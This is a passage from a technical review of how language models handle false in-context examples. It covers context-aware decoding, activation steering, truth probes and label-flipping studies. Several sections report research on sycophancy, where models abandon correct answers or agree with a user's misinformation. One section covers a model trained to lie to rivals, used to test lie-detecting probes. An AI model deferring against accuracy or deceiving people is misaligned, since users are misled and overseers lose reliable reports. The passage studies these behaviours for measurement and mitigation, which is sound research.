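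A negative α pulls the answer back towards the model's parametric knowledge. Suppose a prompt falsely states that the capital of France is Beijing. Only two answers are possible, and the probabilities are invented:

| Setting | α | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context removed | −1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reversed contrast | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary decoding | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Context-aware decoding | 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

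"Paris" scores highest for any α below about −0.39. But with the same probabilities, a model that learned in training that Argentina are world champions would wrongly reject a true report that Spain has since beaten them.

*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the passage and the model's memory support different answers, the switch between them always occurs at some α between −1 and 0. A positive α is past the switch, so it can only strengthen the passage's answer. The theory covers a choice between two tokens at one step, and the researchers tested it on complete answers.

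### Tests on false passages

To test both directions, Jiang and colleagues first asked each model three versions of every question without a passage. A fact counted as known if the model got all three right, and as unknown if it got all three wrong. They then paired known facts with true and false passages, and unknown facts with true passages, using 400 questions in each group. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

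| Model | Method | Unknown fact, true passage | Known fact, false passage | Known fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| | Context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| | Adaptive routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary decoding | 91.3 | 5.3 | 82.8 |
| | Context-aware decoding | 70.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| | Adaptive routing | 88.0 | 22.5 | 82.0 |
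| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| | Context-aware decoding | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| | Adaptive routing | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary decoding | 86.5 | 1.8 | 93.8 |
| | Context-aware decoding | 66.0 | 0.5 | 72.5 |
| | Adaptive routing | 84.3 | 17.0 | 93.8 |

Context-aware decoding at α = 1 lowers accuracy after a false passage to nearly zero. *CoCoA* (2025) and two other methods adjust the strength of the contrast to the amount of conflict, but their accuracy after false passages was also below 3.5%.

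Subtracting the no-context run also affects when the model stops writing, which is another reason for the low scores after true passages. Llama-3-8B kept copying the passage after it had given the right answer. Qwen2.5 stopped too soon and wrote "Greenland" for "Greenland shark", and Mistral sometimes produced rows of underscores. Word-for-word matching counts all of these as errors. This may partly explain why Shi and colleagues saw gains on ordinary reading-comprehension questions where Jiang and colleagues saw losses.

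Jiang and colleagues also tested negative values of α. The next table compares leaving the context out with a mild reversal.

| Model | Known fact, false passage: α = −1 | Known fact, false passage: α = −0.25 | Unknown fact, true passage: α = −1 | Unknown fact, true passage: α = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92 | 18 | 2 | 71 |
| Llama-3 Instruct | 82 | 5 | 0 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 16 | 0 | 66 |
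| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 4 | 0 | 73 |

Reversing the sign recovers right answers after false passages, as the formula predicts. But a mild reversal recovers few of them, and a full reversal loses nearly everything the model could learn from a true passage. In Llama-3 Instruct, most answers switch around α = −0.5, so there is little room for a compromise.

### Choosing the sign at each step

Jiang and colleagues' adaptive routing chooses the sign of α separately for each token. If the highest probability in the run with the passage exceeds the highest in the run without it, α is positive, and otherwise it is negative. The size of α is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

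In the example with Paris, the model gives its answer a probability of 90% without the passage and 80% with it, so the sign is negative. The rescaled divergence is 0.40, so α = −0.40. This is just past the switching point of −0.39, and the answer becomes "Paris", with a probability of 51%. If the false passage had raised the probability of "Beijing" to 95%, the method would have chosen the positive sign and strengthened the error. A persuasive false paragraph can easily have that effect, which may be why the method still fails on at least two-thirds of the false passages.

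The researchers compared this rule with others for deciding which source to trust. Checking whether the two runs prefer different words was barely better than chance, since a disagreement doesn't show which side is right, but comparing confidence did better.

Adaptive routing has drawbacks that don't show in the averages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with correct passages, it lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4%, though it raised Llama-3-8B's from 31.6% to 36.4%. For facts the model already knows, deleting the passage works much better. Llama-3-8B would then answer about 92% of the questions correctly whether the passage was true or false, while with adaptive routing it scores 33% after false passages and 77% after true ones. Adaptive routing is worth using only when many questions concern facts the model doesn't know. It also needs the model's output probabilities,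 so it can't work with services that return only text.

No study directly compares contrasting layers with head rescaling. Li and colleagues used context-aware decoding as one baseline when the model had to follow the passage, but they tested no contrastive method when it had to resist a false passage.

### Contrasting two sets of examples

The same idea applies to demonstrations. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) runs a prompt once with its original examples and once with deliberately mismatched ones, then computes

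new logits = original logits + α · (original logits − mismatched logits)

The aim is to strengthen what the model learns from the pairing of inputs and labels. To build a mismatched example, the method keeps the label and replaces the input with one that has a different label in the collection. Swapping labels instead could make one label more frequent in the prompt and bias the model towards it.

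The method relies on the original labels being right. Suppose every label in a collection of film reviews is flipped, so that "A warm, funny film" is labelled "Negative". The method replaces that review with one labelled "Positive", which in this collection is a bad review. The new pair, a bad review labelled "Negative", is correct, so the method would subtract the influence of correct examples. If the wrong label has a probability of 0.70 after the flipped examples and 0.20 after the correct ones, α = 1 would raise it to 0.96. With α = −1, the original logits would cancel out, and the model would answer from the accidentally correct examples. Both results are also predictions from the formula.

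A similar risk applies to a model's own reasoning. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) contrasts a run that includes the model's written reasoning with a run on the question alone, using a positive sign so that the answer depends more on the reasoning. If the reasoning relies on a false rule from the prompt, this would make the model follow that rule more closely.

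## Steering activations toward truthful answers

DoLa and context-aware decoding change how a model picks words from finished predictions. Activation steering works earlier, by adding a fixed vector to the model's intermediate values, or activations, as it writes. If one direction in the activations separates true answers from false ones, pushing them along it might make the model more truthful. The best-known version, inference-time intervention (ITI), raised the share of truthful answers by Meta's LLaMA-7B from 32% to 49% on questions about common misconceptions, but the prompts in that test contained no false examples. A few later experiments steered models after false statements or a user's objection, with mixed results. The main risk is that a direction pointing toward true answers in a neutral prompt may point toward false ones in a misleading prompt.

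### How the shift works

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, started from a gap between LLaMA-7B's answers and the information in its activations. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, a simple classifier that read the activations was about 40 percentage points more accurate at judging whether answers were true than the model was at answering the questions. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the classifier would score 50% by guessing, while a model writing its own answers would not.

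Their procedure has a preparation stage:

1. Pair each of the 817 questions with its listed true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs.
2. Run the model on each pair and save the output x of every attention head at the last token.
3. For each head, train a linear probe that estimates the probability of a true answer as sigmoid(θ · x). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Train on four-fifths of the pairs and measure accuracy on the rest.
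4. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
5. For each of these heads, take the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. Scale it to length 1 and call it θ.
6. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.

Many heads' probes were no better than chance, while the best, in layer 14, reached 83.3%. When the model then writes an answer, ITI changes each chosen head at every new token:

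new output = output + α · σ · θ

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (0.2, −0.5), with θ = (0.6, 0.8), σ = 0.1 and α = 15. The shift has length 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, so it adds (0.9, 1.2), and the output becomes (1.1, 0.7). The head's position along θ moves from −0.28 to 1.22.

Li and colleagues chose K = 48, about 5% of LLaMA-7B's heads, and α = 15. If the outputs for true and false answers each follow a bell curve, 83% accuracy implies that their averages are only about two standard deviations apart. A shift of 15 standard deviations therefore moves an output far beyond the usual range for true answers.

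The vector is also the same for every question, so its direct effect on the final scores is to favour roughly the same words each time. It can't by itself choose "Paris" for one question and "Rome" for another, so later layers have to combine the shift with the question. But a constant vector can be written into the model's weights once, and the model then runs at its usual speed.

The effect of steering depends on the direction used. When the strength was tuned separately for each direction, a random direction barely changed LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers, from 30.5% without steering to 31.2%. Using the probe's weights as the direction raised the score to 34.8%, and using the difference between the average activations for truthful and false answers raised it to 42.3%.

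### Scores on common misconceptions

Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the written answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. When people checked the grades, they found that the models slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. The main score is the truthfulness rate multiplied by the informativeness rate. The table's informativeness column is the main score divided by the truthfulness rate. Alpaca and Vicuna are LLaMA models further trained to follow instructions.

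| Model | Method | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Unmodified | 31.6 | 97 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| | ITI | 49.1 | 89 | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| | Few-shot prompt | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| | Few-shot prompt and ITI | 53.5 | 96 | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | Unmodified | 32.7 | 99 | 32.5 | 27.8 |
| | ITI | 66.6 | 98 | 65.1 | 31.9 |
| Vicuna | Unmodified | 55.6 | 93 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
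| | ITI | 88.6 | 84 | 74.0 | 38.9 |

On LLaMA-7B, ITI raised the product by 13 points, close to DoLa's gain on the same model. A few-shot prompt of solved benchmark questions raised it by 19. ITI and the few-shot prompt both used 5% of the questions, so the same data helped more as correct examples in the prompt than as a basis for steering. Adding ITI to the few-shot prompt raised the product by two more points but did not improve multiple-choice results.

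The results for Alpaca and Vicuna look much stronger, but for these models ITI was fitted on half of the benchmark at a time and tested on the other half. Vicuna's gain also came with more evasive answers, as its informativeness fell by nine points.

The side effects grow with α. As Li and colleagues increased α, the product rose and then fell, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often. At the setting in the table, LLaMA-7B's average loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which is about a 38% increase in perplexity (e^0.32 ≈ 1.38). For Vicuna, the same measure doubled.

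The researchers then applied the TruthfulQA directions, unchanged, to other question sets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. On the first two sets, the model only had to choose between the true answer and one plausible false answer written by GPT-4. These gains are small, but they suggest the directions aren't specific to misconceptions.

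TruthfulQA tests misconceptions that models learn in training, not errors in the prompt, so its scores don't show whether steering stops a model from copying wrong labels. No one seems to have published a test of inference-time intervention (ITI) on prompts with permuted labels.

### Later methods and newer models

Truthfulness steering has held up better on newer models than DoLa did. *LinEAS* (2025) trains the intervention on all layers together. With 1,024 training samples, it and a rival method raised TruthfulQA multiple-choice accuracy by up to about 5% on the measure that requires the best answer to rank first, and by up to 7% on the measure that counts the probability of all true answers. *REAL* (2025) keeps ITI's shift but selects the 48 heads differently, which improved both measures. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026)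 reports a rise of about 17% in the product score on Llama-3-8B, while more than 96% of answers stayed informative.

Other work tries to reduce the side effects of steering every input in the same direction with the same strength. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) uses several directions for different kinds of error and sets the strength according to how truthful the current activation looks. *IDEEA* (2026) picks a direction for each input and reports that this avoids "refusal collapse", a failure of ITI that resembles the drift towards "I have no comment". In *Steering by Influence* (2026), the method with the highest truthfulness scores often lowered MMLU accuracy and made text less fluent. Excluding the first and last layers from steering weakened its effect but kept the model much more stable.

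Steering does not always work better than plain prompting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) cites one comparison in which prompts beat steering and another in which steering elicited honesty only weakly. It attributes much of steering's weaker performance to poor data for finding the direction. Steering with the paper's own honesty direction corrected misbehaviour in four settings, where the causes included the prompt, changes to the weights and incentives in the environment. These settings tested misaligned behaviour rather than the copying of factual mistakes.

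### Steering after false statements

The closest test to the problem of false examples comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. Llama-3-8B had to complete a sentence about the language a person speaks, after either true or false sentences of the same kind. When two false sentences came first, the right answer was 4.55 times less likely than after true ones. The researchers then changed the activations in layer 11:

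new activation = activation + 3 · (average for true statements − average for false statements)

After this shift, the right answer tended to become more likely, even when the preceding sentences were false. This is direct evidence that steering can counteract a misleading context, but it covers one model and one kind of fact, with 128 sets of preceding sentences. The experiment also measured the probability of the right answer, which can rise without changing the answer the model prints.

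Ravfogel and colleagues propose an explanation for why models adopt errors from their context. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model can therefore predict text better if it detects a false statement and raises the probability of more to follow. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial data with this property. The models quickly memorised the facts, but only much later developed a direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones. From then on, a false statement made them less confident of the right answer to the next question.

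On this account, steering makes the preceding text look truthful, and the model then relies on its memory again. This effect may not carry over to permuted labels. In the artificial data the false answers were random, so the best response to a falsehood was to spread probability over many answers. Permuted labels follow a consistent rule, and GPT-J learns to favour one wrong label. If steering made mislabelled film reviews look truthful, the model might follow the wrong rule more closely. An experiment could easily test this prediction.

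### Steering when a user objects

A user's mistaken opinion is another kind of misleading context. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models TruthfulQA questions, then replied with doubts such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The models often abandoned a correct answer. This is a form of sycophancy, deferring to the user at the expense of accuracy.

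The researchers trained a probe on each head to distinguish responses that gave in from those that did not. They then steered the best heads away from giving in, using the same kind of shift as ITI. The table compares this with a system prompt that tells the model to stay truthful and not agree blindly. The last column shows the share of correct first answers that the model abandoned.

| Model | Method | First answer correct (%) | Second answer correct (%) | Correct answers abandoned (%) |
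|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Unmodified | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 |
| | System prompt | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| | Steered heads | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unmodified | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| | System prompt | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| | Steered heads | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |

The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. If so, Llama abandoned 44 of 85 correct answers before steering and 21 of 84 after it, a drop too large to be chance. Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 before and 31 of 90 after, which could easily be chance. Gemma's second answers improved mostly because it corrected more of its own mistakes, 29 instead of 19. Llama corrected 20 before and 18 after, so steering did not make either model noticeably less likely to correct its errors.

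Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along ITI's truthful direction. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as before. The two directions had little in common. Their average cosine similarity was −0.22 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), and they shared only about a third of their top 32 heads.

The sycophancy direction transferred unevenly to other questions. Steering reduced the share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, but by less than one percentage point on ARC, a set of science questions. It reduced Llama's share by five points on MMLU and seven on ARC, and the system prompt reduced Llama's share on MMLU by about as much as steering did.

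A user may also state a false claim outright. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes a test in which a model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in only 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement moderately reduced agreement with misinformation and barely changed agreement with true claims, though that rate was already too low to fall much.

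Other evidence suggests that deference and useful learning from context share some mechanisms. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that deleting a tiny set of weights behind sycophancy also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

### Evidence that the direction reverses

ITI and most of its successors find the truthful direction in short, neutral prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning. They trained a classifier on the activations of Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, as it processed right and wrong answers to yes/no questions such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then summed a margin over held-out questions:

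margin = sum of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

If the right answer scores 2.0 and the wrong one −1.5, the question adds 3.5 to the margin. If a misleading conversation changes the scores to −1.0 and 1.2, the question subtracts 2.2 instead, and the classifier ranks the wrong answer as more factual.

One prompt closely resembles false demonstrations. The user announces "opposite day", and two questions with wrong answers follow, including the answer that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the two wrong examples. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%. Steering along the original direction here would presumably favour wrong answers.

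However, the user had asked for wrong answers, so the model was following instructions. In neutral prompts, the true answer is also the one the situation calls for, so the classifier may have learned to recognise what the situation calls for rather than what is true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it on both neutral and opposite-day prompts to find a direction that stays the same whether or not the user wants wrong answers.

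Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to discuss its own consciousness, and in another it appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. Gemma had not written these conversations; the researchers pasted them into the prompt. On questions about chakras, the direction's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero and the margin became negative, while on general facts accuracy was still 95% and the margin stayed about the same. A false context may therefore reverse the direction on the very questions where a user needs it to work.

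Science-fiction stories, which are openly fictional, changed the margin much less, so playing a role seems to matter more than reading false content. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little reliable change. Qwen3-14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal but answered the other questions too inaccurately for a fair test.

The researchers also steered the model along a different direction, one that predicts a "yes" just before the answer. With no prior conversation, this made "yes" more likely. It also did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "yes" less likely. Although this direction predicts "yes" rather than truth, the result shows that the same vector can have opposite effects in different contexts.

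Smaller changes also weaken steering. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between truth vectors with and without a passage, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. A push of size s along the old direction moves the activation along the new one by

effective push = s · cos(angle)

The push falls to half at 60 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees, and it reverses at larger angles. The angle was near 90 degrees in the early layers, smallest in the middle layers and sometimes larger again in the late layers. It was consistently larger when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge than when the passage agreed with it. Adarsh and colleagues computed a separate vector for each statement, so some of the angle may be noise.

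The middle layers look like the best place to steer, and the most informative head that Li and colleagues found was in layer 14 of 32. But the context somewhat affects those layers too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that truth probes generally respond to preceding sentences, including ones that should not affect whether a statement is true.

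### Evidence that truth stays readable

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that wrong examples in the prompt barely moved the direction that separates true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements, with no examples in the prompt, and applied them to the model's activations on MMLU questions. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones almost equally well whether the prompt had five correct examples or two correct and three wrong ones.

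This seems to conflict with the opposite-day result, but differences in set-up could explain it. Opposite day establishes a rule for the next answer, which three unrelated mistakes don't. The probes also read layer 12, and in the related Llama-2-7B, Halawi and colleagues found that wrong labels start to lower accuracy between layers 13 and 17, so Bao and colleagues may have measured the representation before the examples could change it. Depth alone can't explain Gemma's results, though, because its reversals appeared as soon as the direction became readable, about a third of the way through the network.

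A reversed probe also doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case of 1 above a randomly chosen case of 0. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 0 means that the probe ranks every such pair in the wrong order.

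Gemma-2-9B was trained to lie to every rival. A probe fitted only on its conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true value and the expected answer always match, so the fitting data can't show which one the probe has learned to detect. The two probes' directions differed by 54 to 58 degrees in the last layer of four models.

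The game is an easier test than real questions because the prompt states the secret, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. The better probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. Jayabahu measured only whether the information was present, not whether steering along the new direction would make the model report it.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found a similar pattern in models playing characters who assert falsehoods. A standard truth probe performed close to chance on them. Reading the activations at the end of the model's turn helped considerably, and the best probe also used questions that the model had to answer with the opposite of the truth.

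### What this means for steering after wrong examples

These results fit two accounts of what happens when a context is misleading. The model may still represent the right answer, in which case steering can bring it out. Ravfogel and colleagues' shift supports this account most directly, since it raised the probability of right answers after false sentences. Alternatively, the representation may follow the context, in which case steering strengthens the error. Lampinen and colleagues' reversals support this second account, although they steered along a direction for "yes" rather than the truthful one.

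Both accounts can be true of the same activations. Jayabahu's probes show that the truth can still be read from them even when a direction fitted on neutral prompts points the wrong way. Suppose a bad film review follows several mislabelled ones. Steering with such a direction favours "Negative" if the direction marks the true sentiment, but "Positive", the copied label, if it marks the expected answer.

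A better steering direction would come from prompts that include both correct and false examples, so that the true answer sometimes differs from the expected one. This requires labelled prompts with known errors, and the direction would guard mainly against the kinds of error in those prompts. Lampinen and colleagues trained their classifier on opposite-day prompts, but it still reversed during the role-play.

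## The cost to learning from correct or unusual examples

Suppose a short seller, who profits when share prices fall, wants a language model to sort financial news by whether it helps her. She labels "Profits fell by a third" as "Positive" and "Orders hit a record" as "Negative", and does the same for six more headlines. An analyst who wants ordinary sentiment labels pastes in the same eight examples because a bug in his script swapped the labels. The prompts are identical, but the short seller wants the swapped label on the next headline and the analyst wants the usual one.

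A repair that works from the prompt alone can't serve both users who swap labels by mistake and users who swap them on purpose, and which group it should serve depends on how common each is. If someone mislabels one example in ten at random, the chance of getting eight out of eight wrong is one in a hundred million, so a consistent swap almost always means a systematic error or a deliberate rule. Removing heads from GPT-J worked best on permuted labels, which are also the kind of "error" that a user is most likely to have intended.

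A repair that weakens the influence of the examples could also leave the model guessing at a firm's private codes for complaints, such as "K4" and "R9", as early exit did with the labels "A" and "B".

### Learning swapped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) is the best-known early test of deliberately swapped labels. Wei and colleagues gave OpenAI and Google models 16 examples per class in six two-class tasks, flipped a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers against the ordinary labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, at which point it gave the swapped label 77.5% of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to chance.

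Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger, and found that instruction tuning weakened it. When every label in the examples was flipped, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% against the original labels because they often followed the flipped ones, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing.

Later work found a less sudden change. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested LLaMA and Falcon models on nine tasks, with from zero examples to as many as the prompt could hold. The models learned flipped labels well enough to do better than chance, and the researchers say their results don't support the claim that small models ignore flipped labels.

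The larger models did not fully override their training either. They stayed less certain with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, and adding examples eventually stopped helping. On film reviews, this gap in uncertainty (measured as entropy) was 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter one. On news topics, the gap was larger for the bigger model, at 1.00 compared with 0.75. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as they saw more examples.

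The number of examples may explain some of the disagreement. Krishna Kumar used at most eight. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the swapped label no more than 55.3% of the time on any of his eight tasks, and on news topics it did so 20.8% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. He concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't redefine labels from a few examples, and cites a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But his formula counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible, so the rate would be zero for any model.

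In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a Mistral model had to separate illicit promotion from harmless text with the labels "benign" and "illicit" swapped. It did poorly with fewer than 16 examples. With more, it caught up to its performance with the ordinary labels and sometimes slightly exceeded it. This result comes from one two-class task, and sorting text into many categories was harder.

Sometimes the examples are correct and the model's training misleads it. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, some of which contradict what the models learned about the world. In counting tasks, the right answer often had a probability near zero without examples, and 16 examples raised it substantially. An intervention that pulled answers back towards what the model learned in training would undo that gain.

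The same flexibility is a drawback when the examples are bad. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023) use a theoretical model and tests on LLaMA to argue that larger models are more easily distracted by noise than smaller ones.

### Labels with no meaning of their own

Wei and colleagues also replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On the sentence-pair task RTE, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. Instruction tuning helped with these replaced labels, improving the 8-billion-parameter PaLM by 9.6%, although it had made models worse at following swapped labels.

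To build a task that no model could have seen in training, Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the researchers and asked models which of the two had written each one. All but one of the models did better than chance. The labels "A" and "B" were equally easy to learn whichever way they were assigned. Arbitrary labels took more examples to learn than the usual ones, but fewer than flipped ones.

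Models may rely on the labels in a prompt even when those labels are nonsense. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that six models with up to 8 billion parameters treat the labels they have seen as the complete list of possible answers. When the examples used five made-up labels, the models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five. A firm that labels its data with private codes would want this behavior. But when every example had the same label, even a sensible one, accuracy fell to 12% or less.

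How a model learns such labels matters for any repair that removes heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced it in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Take a prompt in which complaints have the label "bar" and compliments have "foo":

1. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers write down the class of the sentence before it. The vector at "bar" now holds both the label and the fact that it followed a complaint.
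2. At the question, the model works out the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers attend to labels whose stored class matches, and copy them.

To test this, Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class and kept the label. This lowered the right answer's lead by 2.87 nats, so the odds in its favour fell by a factor of about 18 (e^2.87). Replacing the original sentence with another of the same class changed the lead by only 0.08 nats.

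The heads in step 3 attend to the labels of similar examples and promote them, which is also how Halawi and colleagues described false induction heads. The heads that spread a wrong "Positive" may therefore be largely the same ones that let a model learn "foo". This is an inference from the matching descriptions, since Gao and Gao didn't study GPT-J.

If the example in the context is correct, the damage from removing a few heads depends on how widely the contributions to the answer are spread across heads. No single head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats, so removing five takes away at most 1.0 nat of direct contribution. In that worst case, an answer that leads by 1.3 nats would go from odds of 3.7 to 1 to odds of 1.35 to 1. But if the answers are "foo" and "bar", the model has no remembered answer to make up for the loss.

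### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Gao and Gao studied sentence classification with two labels. For other tasks, such as translating words or completing a list of capitals, the strongest evidence on copying heads comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task the examples demonstrate.

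Their search for induction heads uses a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. A head scores highly if, at each token in the second copy, it attends to the token that came next in the first. Their search for function-vector heads measures how well a head can restore a task that the prompt has garbled:

function-vector score = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced by its average on good prompts) − P(right answer on the garbled prompt)

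Suppose a prompt pairs countries with shuffled capitals and then asks for the capital of Egypt, and the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.05. The experimenter replaces one head's output with its average output over prompts with correct capitals, and the probability rises to 0.12. The head's score on this prompt is the increase, 0.07. The actual scores are averages over many prompts and 26 tasks.

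Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models: seven sizes of Pythia from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. In each model, they compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores to the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But the average function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and the average induction head had a similarly high function-vector score.

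Because of that correlation, switching off many high-scoring induction heads also switches off some function-vector heads, and researchers can wrongly attribute the whole loss to induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the removals a second time, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

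They removed between 1 and 20% of a model's heads by mean ablation and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that had played no part in choosing the heads. Each prompt had ten correct examples. The results appear as curves, with no percentages in the text, but the pattern is clear:

- With the exclusion rule, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads.
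- Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially even when the induction heads stayed in place.
- The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

Zero ablation gave similar results. This casts doubt on the earlier finding that removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B took away most of the benefit of examples. Some of those heads may also have been function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test those two models, though, so the question is still open.

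Induction heads did matter for a different measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues used a version of this measure when they proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning.

Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step towards the more abstract ability of function-vector heads. If so, a model might need to learn to copy before it could learn anything else from examples, and training against copying would be a bad idea.

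### Training a model not to copy

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, by Kerem Şahin and colleagues, tested this by training models from scratch. Their method, HAPAX, ignores a model's errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. If a text contains "The cat sat" and later repeats it, HAPAX ignores errors on the second "cat" and the second "sat", because the pairs "The cat" and "cat sat" have both occurred before. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 training steps, a control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random copied about as well as a normal one (93.5% against 93.7%), while the HAPAX model scored 13.3%.

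The table compares two one-billion-parameter models on 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce rather than find in the prompt. Each prompt contained five examples. The correct answer can still appear in the prompt by chance, when one of the examples has the same label, so the last two columns use only prompts in which it never appears. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Type of task (number) | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer absent | HAPAX, answer absent |
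|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On average, models trained with HAPAX learned from examples almost as well as normally trained models, and they did better when the prompt did not contain the answer. They also still developed function-vector heads. So a model can learn to pick up tasks from examples without first becoming good at copying.

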